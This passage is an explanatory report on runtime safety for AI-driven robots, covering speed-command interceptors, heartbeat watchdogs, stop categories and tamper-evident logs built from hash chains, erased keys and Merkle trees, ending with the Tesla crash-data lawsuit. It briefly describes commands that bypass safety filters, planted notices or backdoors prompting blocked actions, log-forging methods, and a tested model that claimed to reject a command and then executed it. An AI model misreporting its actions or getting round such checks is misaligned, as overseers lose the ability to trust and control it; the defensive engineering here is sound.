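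The hospital robot could get stuck at a doorway. If it is 0.5 m wide and must keep 0.3 m clear on both sides, it needs an opening of 1.1 m and will not enter a narrower one. A designer might allow a smaller clearance to a fixed door frame at very low speed while keeping the full 0.3 m for people. The robot would then have to distinguish door frames from people, and a perception error could reduce its clearance around a patient.

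A filter that measures distance in every direction would also slow the robot for anyone standing beside its path. Checking only the area the robot is about to drive through avoids many of these unnecessary slowdowns. But it gives less warning if someone steps into the path, so slowing somewhat for people at its edge is worth the lost time.

### Commands that take another route

The methods above work only if the command goes through the filter. In *ROSClaw*, the navigation software generates speeds that bypass it. Robot arms have a similar gap. Park and colleagues filter the gripper's movement, but a separate controller then determines how the joints bend, so the elbow may hit something even while the gripper follows a safe path.

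Placing the hospital robot's interceptor right before the motors closes the gap only if every program that can generate a speed goes through it, so the designer has to trace them all. Besides the motion controller, there may be a joystick for moving the robot by hand, a routine that parks it on its charger and a maintenance port. These are all legitimate sources of motion, but a designer may be tempted to connect them straight to the motors because they don't seem like part of the AI. Permissions on the speed topic help, but the motor electronics should also be physically unable to accept commands from anything except the interceptor.

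Blocking a command may also fail to stop the robot, because some motor controllers hold the last speed they received until a new command arrives. If the interceptor discards a dangerous command and sends nothing in its place, the hospital robot continues at the last approved speed, perhaps 1.0 m/s towards the same patient. The interceptor therefore has to replace each refused command with a safe one, which at that distance is a command to brake.

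## Detecting a stalled component and bringing the robot to a safe state

If the hospital robot's motion controller crashes halfway down a corridor, the interceptor has no new speed command to check, and the motors may keep turning at the last speed they received. A liveness monitor has to detect that commands have stopped arriving, and the robot then has to stop without causing a different accident.

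### Four kinds of timer

The simplest method is a heartbeat. The motion controller sends a short signal every 50 ms, and the monitor restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer runs out, the monitor treats the controller as failed. A deadline works the same way, except that the timer restarts when useful data arrives, such as the next distance reading. A command timeout is built into the motor electronics, which stop the wheels if no new speed command arrives in time, even if the monitor has crashed too.

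A hardware watchdog is a timer on a separate circuit. Software has to reset it regularly, and if the resets stop, the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. According to the documentation of Beam Bots, a robotics framework, the framework's software stop may come milliseconds or seconds late, and it won't run at all if the virtual machine crashes. For any robot near people, the documentation advises adding hardware safety, such as a microcontroller that cuts the power when the software's heartbeat signal stops.

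Drones use similar timers. *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, a guide to the PX4 drone autopilot, describes how PX4 takes commands from another computer, which must send a "proof of life" signal twice a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the drone leaves this mode and lands or takes another action its owner has chosen. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* guide covers the loss of the pilot's remote control. It recommends a short timeout because the drone keeps flying on the pilot's last command until the timeout expires. By default, the drone then holds its position for a few seconds so the pilot can take over before it returns or lands.

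### What ROS 2 detects

ROS 2 has settings for both deadlines and heartbeats. According to its *Quality of Service settings* guide, a deadline is the longest expected time between messages on a topic. The heartbeat setting, called liveliness, tracks whether a publisher has signaled that it is alive within a set period, called the lease duration. When either limit passes, ROS 2 raises an event but doesn't stop the robot, so the developer has to write a function that responds.

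By default both periods are unspecified, which the underlying software usually treats as infinite, so they never trigger an alarm. Setting a deadline on only one side can also prevent the two sides from connecting. If the hospital robot's interceptor requests a speed command at least every 50 ms but the motion controller has no deadline set, ROS 2 does not connect them and the robot never moves.

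A third setting, lifespan, discards messages that are too old. This keeps the robot from executing a speed command that sat in a queue during a stall, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks are synchronized.

Burek (2019) points out in the design article for these settings, *ROS QoS*, that ROS 2 measures a deadline when its communication layer receives a message, which may be well before the application reads it. Distance readings could therefore arrive on time and pile up unread. ROS 2 also delivers the missed-deadline alarm only when the receiving program checks for events, so a monitor inside an overloaded program may respond late. The monitor should run separately from the components it watches.

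### When the heartbeat outlives the work

ROS 2's usual liveliness setting is automatic. The standard behind it, as quoted by Burek, recommends this setting only for detecting that a whole process has failed, because it misses logic errors inside a running process. According to the current guide, a message from any of a node's publishers counts for all of them, so a motion controller that still reports its battery level would count as alive even if it had stopped calculating speeds.

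PX4 has the same gap when it communicates through ROS 2, because the proof-of-life signal is separate from the target position or speed. If the targets stop but the signal continues, PX4 doesn't trigger its failsafe. A drone whose planner froze after requesting a forward speed could keep flying at that speed. MAVLink, another protocol PX4 supports, avoids this problem because the targets themselves serve as the signal.

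A challenge-response watchdog requires correct replies as well as a repeated signal. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* guide describes one for Spot, a four-legged robot. Each time a remote program checks in, the robot sends it a new number, and the program must send that number back with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a program stuck repeating its last message can't keep the motors on.

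A small loop could flip the digits even while the rest of the program hung, so the hospital robot's answer should depend on the program's real work. The functions that read the distance sensor, check for obstacles and calculate the speed could each contribute one part of the answer, and if any of them failed to run, the answer would be wrong.

Even that wouldn't catch a planner that keeps running without making progress, like the one in the tests by Bajrami and colleagues that issued the stop command hundreds of times. A progress check could require the planner to finish its reply within 10 s and the robot to get closer to its destination within 30 s. These limits have to be much longer than the motion controller's because the planner normally takes 1 to 3 s to respond. A planner that stops responding is also less urgent than a stalled motion controller, because the robot can still finish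 its current step and wait if the motion controller and sensors work.

Messages can also keep arriving, but late or at irregular intervals. *AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a tool for PX4 drones, checks for this without intervening in control. In a simulated circular flight, it gave no warning when its developer delayed the AI's output by up to 80 ms. At 150 ms it warned of irregular commands throughout, and at 300 ms it also reported that the commands had gone stale. The developer tested it only in simulation, so the right thresholds for a real drone may differ.

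The last check compares commanded motion with measured motion. zc_Liu's *runtime_integrity* is a ROS 2 tool for cases where speed commands continue but the robot no longer follows them. It is meant for diagnosis and record-keeping, and zc_Liu says it does not replace a safety controller or a hardware emergency stop. PX4 similarly checks its motors and can report a failure when a motor draws too little current for the command it received.

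The comparison has to allow for the robot's response time. After 0.1 s of braking from full speed, the hospital robot should still be moving at 0.8 m/s, so a monitor that compared its speed with the commanded zero would raise a false alarm. If it is still moving at 1.0 m/s, the brakes have probably failed. The monitor also needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as movement relative to the walls, because wheel sensors read zero when the wheels lock and the robot slides on a wet floor.

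### Following a task from start to finish

In ROS 2, a delivery is an action, meaning a long task that reports its progress. Each action uses two topics and three services, and a tool that monitors these five channels separately can't match messages to deliveries. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the ROSMonitoring tool to link the messages using the identifier that ROS 2 gives each goal.

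ROSMonitoring sits between the program that requests a task and the program that carries it out. It sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against formal rules. If a request breaks a rule, ROSMonitoring returns a rejection, because discarding the request would leave the requesting program waiting for an answer. If the task has already started, ROSMonitoring has to cancel it, since blocking the progress reports would only hide the task while it kept running.

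Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One rule banned opening the gripper while the robot was driving:

G (gripper_open_request → !navigation_active)

The robot picked up a box and began a five-metre drive. After two metres, a test program commanded the gripper to open. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with it the gripper stayed closed and the robot kept driving. The hospital robot could use the same kind of rule to keep its medicine drawer locked while it moves.

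In a separate speed test, the monitor added a median of about 5 ms to the shortest actions and 17 ms to the longest. This delay made the nearly instant test actions several times slower, but it would hardly matter for a delivery that takes minutes. The actual delay would be longer, because a delivery would involve more progress reports and the test oracle approved everything without evaluating any rules.

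The monitor waits for the oracle's answer before passing a message on, and all messages to the oracle share one connection. A stalled oracle could therefore block new deliveries and cancellations, so it needs its own heartbeat. Paltrinieri and Ferrando have not yet tested failed servers or late progress reports, the cases that matter most for detecting stalls.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also list other tools that monitor ROS or ROS 2. RTAMT checks rules that include time limits, and it measures how close a signal comes to breaking them. FRET, Ogma and Copilot together generate ROS 2 monitors from structured written requirements. A newer adapter connects monitors written in the RTLola language to ROS topics and services. As far as they know, none of these tools follows an action as a single task.

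### From the last heartbeat to a standstill

The hospital robot's motion controller sends a heartbeat to the safety controller every 50 ms. If 150 ms pass without one, the safety controller triggers the brakes, which take another 50 ms to act. In the worst case, the motion controller fails just after sending a heartbeat, so 200 ms pass before the robot starts to slow. Its stopping distance of 0.45 m from full speed includes this delay.

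Any further delay adds to this distance. For example, if the safety controller checks its timer only every 20 ms, the robot may travel another 2 cm.

A longer timeout causes fewer false stops but lets the robot travel further. Suppose one heartbeat in a hundred goes missing at random, and the safety controller still accepts one that arrives just as the timer runs out. The trade-off is then:

| Timeout | Heartbeats missed in a row | Average time between false stops | Distance to stop |
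|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2 | 8 minutes | 0.40 m |
| 150 ms | 3 | 14 hours | 0.45 m |
| 200 ms | 4 | 58 days | 0.50 m |

Raising the timeout from 100 to 150 ms is clearly worth the extra 5 cm of stopping distance. Sending heartbeats more often would help further. With a heartbeat every 25 ms and a timeout of 100 ms, four in a row would have to go missing to trigger the timeout, which would happen about once a month. The robot would then stop within 0.40 m.

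Heartbeats often go missing in groups. For example, a computer that freezes for 200 ms while writing a large file misses several in a row, and sending them more often doesn't help. The engineer should therefore record the longest pauses during normal operation and either remove their causes or set the timeout longer than those pauses.

Each component needs its own timeout. The distance sensor reports only every 100 ms, so a 150 ms timeout would stop the robot whenever a single reading went missing. A 250 ms timeout would allow for one missing reading, but the robot would then need 0.55 m to stop from full speed.

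*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs two small computers to watch for people near a robot. It detected a missing heartbeat in 52 ms but took 2.01 s to detect a failed sensor, because the team had set the time limit for sensor faults at 2 s to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. The hospital robot would travel two metres in that time before it began to respond.

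### Choosing how to stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* page summarises for its robot arms. The hospital robot could use them like this:

| Category | What happens | On the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut immediately | A backup if controlled braking fails |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then power is cut | The normal response to a fault |
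| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and power stays on | Waiting for the lift |

According to the *Stop Category* page by wenglor, an industrial sensor maker, only stop categories 0 and 1, not category 2, may be used to shut a machine down when there is danger.

Category 0 is the simplest because it doesn't need working software, but the machine may keep moving after the power is cut. If the hospital robot had no brakes and friction slowed it by only 0.2 m/s², it would roll 2.5 m from full speed. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* page warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a stop. The hospital robot should have brakes that power holds open and springs close when the power is lost.

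According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop can also take a robot arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas a category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. A suction gripper may drop its load when it loses power, while a gripper closed by springs keeps its hold. If the arm is holding a heavy object above someone, it may be safest to keep the power on until that person has moved out of the way.

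A drone in flight falls if its motors stop. PX4's responses therefore increase in severity from a warning to hovering, returning home, landing, stopping the motors and finally "flight termination", which can release a parachute. When two faults trigger different responses, the drone takes the more severe one.

The hospital robot also shouldn't drive off by itself when the heartbeat returns, because a nurse may be leaning over it to find out what went wrong. Beam Bots automatically restarts a crashed process a limited number of times, then shuts off the robot's motors and requires an operator to acknowledge the failure. The hospital robot could restart its software with the brakes on and wait for a person to press a button before it moves.

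### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting power may be unsafe for a robot that has to balance. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* guide warns that cutting Spot's motor power abruptly makes it drop, and encourages operators to use a command that makes the robot sit first. The emergency stop button on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ robot makes the joints resist movement without accepting further commands. The company's *emergency stop procedures* page tells users to allow about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and possibly more on a slope.

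A humanoid is taller and has further to fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may cause more harm than the hazard that triggered it. John Keilman reports in Mint that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and he quotes safety engineer Michele Silva's warning that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The makers told Keilman they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

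Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, that fell over when communication failed because its safety controller was outside the robot. Agility then moved the controller into the robot and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled stop if it loses the connection. According to The Robot Report, the controller's safety functions meet Performance Level d, the second highest of five reliability levels for machine safety functions. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which reduces how far it could fall.

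Neura Robotics told Keilman that if a joint stops responding, its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling sideways. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robots' long arms on a heavy wheeled base. Both accounts come from the companies, which don't say how often their methods work. At one car-parts factory, Digit still works behind a plexiglass barrier, which protects people even if the controlled stop fails.

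No international standard covers these robots yet, but ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national experts comment on. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028.

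Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover a humanoid in a public hospital corridor. It would not cover the wheeled delivery robot either, but that robot doesn't need to balance. A hospital has good reason to prefer wheels, since other failures are easier to handle when a robot stays upright without power.

### Halting a robot as an attack

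A fail-closed design gives attackers an easy way to stop the robot. They may need a secret key to forge a command, but they may only have to jam a radio link or flood a network with messages to silence a component. A stopped robot can block a fire door or leave a patient waiting for urgent medicine. If every robot in the hospital depends on a heartbeat from the same server, an attacker can stop them all at once.

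One reply is to keep the urgent checks inside the robot. The heartbeat that triggers the brakes after 150 ms should travel by wire from the motion controller to the safety controller, where a radio jammer can't interrupt it. The robot can respond in stages to losing the hospital's network, because it can still detect obstacles and brake without it. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* guide, Spot records the event after 10 s without contact, starts to return after 15 s, turns off its motors after 25 s and shuts down after 60 s. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* page lists a longer default for its drones, which wait 60 s before returning. The hospital robot could drive to the nearest parking space away from fire doors and wait there.

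The robot could also keep working in a degraded mode when it loses a component it can partly do without. At 0.3 m/s it needs only about 8 cm to stop, so it might continue slowly if one of its two distance sensors failed. But an attacker could force the robot into this mode, for example by disabling the sensor that is harder to fool. A degraded mode should therefore only tighten the robot's limits, and it should end in a full stop if the fault lasts.

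Redundancy is a third way to respond to a stalled component. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, one computer keeps watching for people during the roughly 40 s that the other takes to restart. They tested the system against faults but not attacks. The two computers use the same kind of chip, and if they also share a software flaw, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other. A backup of a different design would be harder to disable, but it costs more to build and maintain.

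None of these replies removes the risk entirely, but letting the robot drive on without a working check would be worse. Anyone can already stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, so the hospital should worry more about where robots stop and how many stop at once. Staff also need a way to release the brakes by hand, so they don't have to drag a 60 kg robot with locked wheels away from the fire door.

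## Keeping a log that shows tampering

The log must hold enough detail to reconstruct what happened, and later changes to it must be detectable. Staff who find the hospital robot beside a fire door with its brakes on need to know which check stopped it and whether anything was really in the way. If the robot has injured a patient, the family, the hospital and the manufacturer will all want answers, and one of them may have a reason to alter the record.

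### What to record

An entry for one motion command might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 1,204,551 |
| Time and clock source | 06:41:31.02 on the recorder's clock, last corrected by the hospital's time server 40 s earlier |
| Input | 0.60 m clear ahead, measured at 06:41:30.96 |
| Proposed action | Drive at 1.0 m/s |
| Decision and reason | Reduce to 0.76 m/s, not enough room to stop |
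| Result of the previous command | 0.80 m/s sent to the motors, 0.83 m/s measured |
| Versions | Hashes of the planner, the interceptor and the settings file |
| Interventions | None: nobody pressed stop or used the joystick |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. Recording the hash of the settings file lets an investigator confirm which speed limit was in force. If the limit has changed since the incident, replaying it with the new limit might give a different decision from the one the robot made.

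The clock matters because the investigator will compare the log with other records. If the robot's clock and a corridor camera's clock differ by half a second, a robot at full speed appears 50 cm away from where it actually was. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard in which a robot's recorder stores both the robot's time and the recorder's own time in case they disagree.

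Camera images don't fit into a 500-byte entry, so the robot can store them separately and log only their hashes. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) uses this method to link log entries to large files of robot data.

The planner's decisions are much rarer than motion commands and need longer entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) suggests that logs for AI agents that use software tools include the action and its result, any human approval, the identity of whoever delegated the task and the material the model had read. On the hospital robot, that material would include text the camera had picked up, so an investigator could find a planted notice.

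Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one incident that Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so the gap may be smaller in real investigations.

Experts disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some model providers may forbid logging it. For the hospital robot, it seems worth keeping where the provider allows it, but only as a clue, because in tests by Bajrami and colleagues a model replied that it had rejected a command and then carried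 it out.

### Why blocked attempts belong in the log

Recording refused actions, as *ROSClaw* does, can reveal problems that a log of completed actions would miss. Suppose the interceptor refuses forty attempts in one night to enter the operating area. Nobody gets hurt, but the attempts could come from a planted notice, a backdoor or a wrong map, and the next one might take a form that the rules don't catch.

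Engineers also need these entries to find false stops. They can't tell whether a stop was necessary without the sensor reading and the reason for the decision.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for software agents, requires the system to store each action's log entry before the action can run, so every action that takes the approved route leaves a record. If the hospital robot loses power just after writing an entry, the log ends with a proposed action and no result, which still shows what the robot was about to do.

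However, braking should never wait for the log. If the storage is full or broken, the robot should still brake when it needs to, but it should refuse new deliveries until someone fixes the storage.

### Linking the entries

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on all the earlier entries:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

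Suppose entry 5 records a speed of 1.0 m/s and someone changes it to 0.5. The hash of the altered entry no longer matches the stored h_5. If the person replaces h_5 as well, h_6 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

The software must write the same content as the same bytes every time, or a harmless difference such as "1.0" versus "1.00" will look like tampering. Li's software sorts the field names and rejects numeric values that aren't ordinary numbers, such as "not a number" (NaN). On a robot, rejecting these values could leave evidence out of the log, because a command with a speed of NaN may be the malformed command an investigator is looking for. The recorder could store such values as text instead.

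A hash chain alone doesn't stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole file. The formula is public, so after changing entry 5 the attacker can recompute every later hash, which leaves a consistent chain with a false entry in it. A day of the hospital robot's log contains 4.32 million entries, which an ordinary computer can rehash in well under a minute.

The end of the chain is even easier to change, because no later hash depends on the last entry. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a test log, a plain chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last.

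### Keys that the robot erases

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect old entries even after an attacker takes over the machine that wrote them. On the hospital robot it would work like this:

1. The robot and a trusted server share a secret starting key, A_0.
2. For each entry, the robot uses the current key to compute a seal on the chain's latest hash: Z_i = MAC(A_i, h_i). MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key.
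3. The robot makes the next key by hashing the current one, A_{i+1} = H(A_i), and erases the current one.

An attacker who takes over at 14:00 finds only the key for the next entry. Hash functions are designed to be infeasible to reverse, so the attacker can't recover the key from 13:59 or put a valid seal on a changed entry from that time. The server still has the first key, A_0, so it can compute every later key and check every seal.

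The attacker can still delete entries but can't replace them, and the server will detect the gap when it next receives the log. If the attacker cuts off the end of the log, the closing entry that the robot writes when it shuts down normally will be missing. A power failure also leaves the log without this entry, so staff would have to investigate both cases.

The method fails if an old key survives anywhere, for example in a backup of the robot's memory. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either, which takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

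A_0 creates a further problem if the hospital and the manufacturer end up in court, because whoever holds it can forge the log as well as check it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that this kind of problem prevents public verification of logs based on shared keys. They also note that anyone can verify logs based on digital signatures using the public key, but that these logs take more computing to write and check.

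### Proving that one entry is genuine

If a court asked about a single entry from noon, the hospital would have to hand over every later entry to prove that the noon entry belongs to the day's chain. Those later entries hold about 1.1 GB of data on other patients' deliveries.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, the proof for one entry is three hashes: its neighbour's, the neighbouring pair's and that of the other group of four. The court's expert combines these with the entry and checks that the result equals the root.

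Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof. For the hospital robot's log of 4.32 million entries, a proof needs at most 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reported that proving one event's place in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB with a plain chain but took 3 KB with their version of the tree. Their version can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, without showing all the entries again. Somebody has to request these proofs, though, because, as they stress, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

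### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

A proof against the root can't reveal tampering if the attacker can replace the root. The robot should regularly send its latest root hash to a party that the attacker doesn't control. Changing any entry covered by that hash will produce a mismatch, even if the attacker recomputes every hash on the robot.

Sending a hash every 60 seconds leaves at most 3,000 entries open to undetected change, because the robot writes 50 a second. The hashes total only about 46 KB a day, so the robot could send them more often. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk system might send one after every privileged action. The hospital robot could send one whenever it opens the medicine drawer, makes an emergency stop or blocks an action. Within the 60 seconds, erasing the keys also protects any entries the robot wrote before the takeover.

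A dishonest log keeper might still show one version to the hospital and another to an investigator, and the two might never compare hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents' work, addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each published hash before anyone accepts it.

The choice of outsider depends on who might be in dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal checks. Two companies that agree beforehand can use a timestamping service or a public log run by a third party. If the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust, the researchers see a case for a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

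The hospital and the manufacturer sign a contract before the robot arrives. They can name a timestamping service in it, so a blockchain seems unnecessary.

The gap grows when the robot loses its connection. After ten minutes in a basement without a signal, the log has 30,000 entries that no outside hash covers yet. The robot should keep recording and send the latest hash when it reconnects. The outsider should also raise an alarm when a hash is late, because an attacker may cut the connection before changing the log, and an operator with something to hide may delay sending the hash.

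### Black boxes for robots

Robot researchers borrowed the recorder from aviation. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that year to record a robot's relevant data, including the internal states behind its decisions. It was still unclear what to record, how often, and how to protect people's privacy.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares the proposal with existing recorders. Flight recorders typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. All overwrite their oldest data when full. The hospital robot writes about 2.2 GB a day, so a 64 GB memory card would hold about 29 days, although the law may require the hospital to keep some records longer. The robot should stop overwriting after a collision, because an intruder could otherwise overwrite the evidence by flooding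 the log with useless entries.

The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues defines fields for sensor readings, motor commands, measured positions, and the robot's decisions with their reasons. Most of these fields are optional, including the one for decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a faulty recorder can't interfere with the robot's movement.

The draft protects each record with a checksum that it describes as non-cryptographic. The checksum detects corruption from a damaged memory card, but someone who edits a record can easily compute a new one. The design is useful as a list of contents, but it would need to chain the records by hash and store hashes outside the log to reveal deliberate changes.

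*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a black box that works on multiple robots because a configuration file lists the data sources to record. If an intruder removes the distance sensor from that file, the log will contain no distances but will also have no broken links. The recorder should therefore log every change to its configuration.

Li's 2026 system adds a hash chain to a record of how a robot represents its surroundings. Li tested it on 103 recordings of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, changing, deleting, swapping and duplicating entries in separate trials on each recording. The system detected tampering in all 412 trials. The comparison software detected none in ordinary text logs, but it checked only whether it could read the logs.

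The mathematics nearly guarantees the perfect score, since each of these changes breaks a link in the chain. Li didn't test removing entries from the end of a log, which the chain can't reveal without a hash stored outside the log or a known number of entries.

### What the protection costs

The chain made Li's logs only 1.72% larger than plain text logs with the same content. But writing was slow because the software rechecked the entire chain before each addition. Adding 100 entries took 2.1 s and adding 500 took 52 s. The hospital robot produces 100 entries in 2 s, so the software would fall behind almost immediately. Li says the software isn't suitable for high-rate data and needs to add entries without repeating all the earlier checks.

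Adding to a chain can be fast. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, including the tree. That time is about a quarter of one percent of the 20 ms between the hospital robot's motion commands. The tests used mostly synthetic data and ran on a laptop-class computer. A robot's smaller processor would probably take longer, but it has plenty of time to spare.

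Signing takes longer. On one processor core, Crosby and Wallach's software handled 1,750 events a second with signatures and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Both rates are far above the robot's 50 events a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 26 ms for preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. That is longer than one motion-control cycle, so the robot should do this work in a separate process that the motion controller never waits for.

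If the robot signs only the hash it sends out each minute, it makes 1,440 signatures a day instead of 4.32 million. Making fewer signatures would also make it practical to use the larger ones designed to resist quantum computers, which Chepuri and Srivastava list as an option. That resistance matters because a court may need to verify a log years after the robot signed it.

Blockchain fees differ between networks and change with demand and the price of the currency. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that storing 1,000 hashes would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, storing one hash a minute from the hospital robot would cost about $9,900 a day on the main network and $3.30 a day on the cheaper one.

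A hospital with many robots can reduce storage by combining their latest hashes in one Merkle tree and storing only the root. *Accountability of Things* (2023) uses a related design for large numbers of smart devices, in which the outside party's storage depends on how finely the log divides time.

Some organisations share a private blockchain instead. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Salimi, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2022) connects such a system to ROS 2 and reports no significant effect on the robots' performance. But if the hospital and its supplier are the only members, they could agree to rewrite the log, and a patient's family would have no outside copy to compare it with.

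### False and missing entries

A hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the recorder wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the beginning. In Dorzhiev's tests, the robot acted on invented distances, which a tamper-evident log would have preserved.

A log can also omit events. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes integrity (nobody changed the recorded entries) from completeness (every relevant event has an entry). An intruder who moves the robot through its maintenance port may leave an intact chain with no record of the movement.

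Zhao proposes comparing the log with a record that the AI system doesn't write. In an invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The mail server shows that one email went out, and the agent's log contains a click on "confirm", but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. This one case disproves the company's claim if the permission server's records are complete, but if some are lost, the auditor may be unable to decide.

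The hospital can draw on similar records of when the lift carried the robot, when the doors opened and what the pharmacy loaded. If the lift carried the robot at 06:41 and the robot's log contains no such trip, the log is incomplete. The lift, door and pharmacy systems should have separate passwords and administrators, because an intruder who can change all the records can make them match.

A recorder on the main computer depends on what that computer reports, but one attached to the safety controller can directly record wheel speed and the commands that reach the motors, even when an intruder controls the planner. The recorder should accept new entries but have no command for changing old ones.

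Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using protected hardware that can prove to an outsider that it is running the published recording software. They haven't built this, and they acknowledge that an attacker might still steal the key these proofs depend on.

### Who can read the log

A hospital robot that records its surroundings collects conversations, faces and medicine deliveries. Staff need some of this to investigate an accident, but a technician repairing a wheel has no reason to see patients' names. Schneier and Kelsey's design gives each type of entry its own permissions. The trusted server releases decryption keys only for the types a person may read, and the keys let that person decrypt the entries but not alter them.

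Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each entry, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key opens every entry in it.

Privacy rules may require the hospital to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that reveals deletions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for AI agents, resolves most of this conflict by encrypting the sensitive part of each entry and including only its hash in the chain. The hospital can then erase the encrypted part without breaking the chain. The system logs each erasure, so nobody can use a privacy request to remove evidence unnoticed.

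*Mandato* (2026), another system for AI agents, also stores hashes in place of some personal values. A plain hash hides a short value poorly, because someone who suspects that an entry refers to one of the hospital's 300 patients can hash all 300 names and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each name before hashing prevents this.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a car crash shows what can happen when one side of a dispute controls the record. In 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said in the lawsuit it could not find data about the crash, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025).

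The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the key data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, where it was marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" from the car. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, reports that the car uploaded it within about three minutes of the crash.

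PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* cites the Post's explanation that it was standard practice at the time for the car to upload its crash data and then mark its own copy for deletion. This left the easily accessible copy with the company the family was suing. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The company said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to a news report carried by Value the Markets.

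In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable, although the driver had admitted being distracted. The jury awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that lawyers at the trial had suggested that Tesla deleted data, but the verdict doesn't show how much that influenced the jury.

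If the car had logged the upload and the deletion in a hash chain, and an outsider had held the latest hash, the family could have shown from the start that the car had sent the snapshot. The court could also have used the snapshot's hash to check whether any file Tesla produced was the original. The hash chain would not have recovered the file itself.

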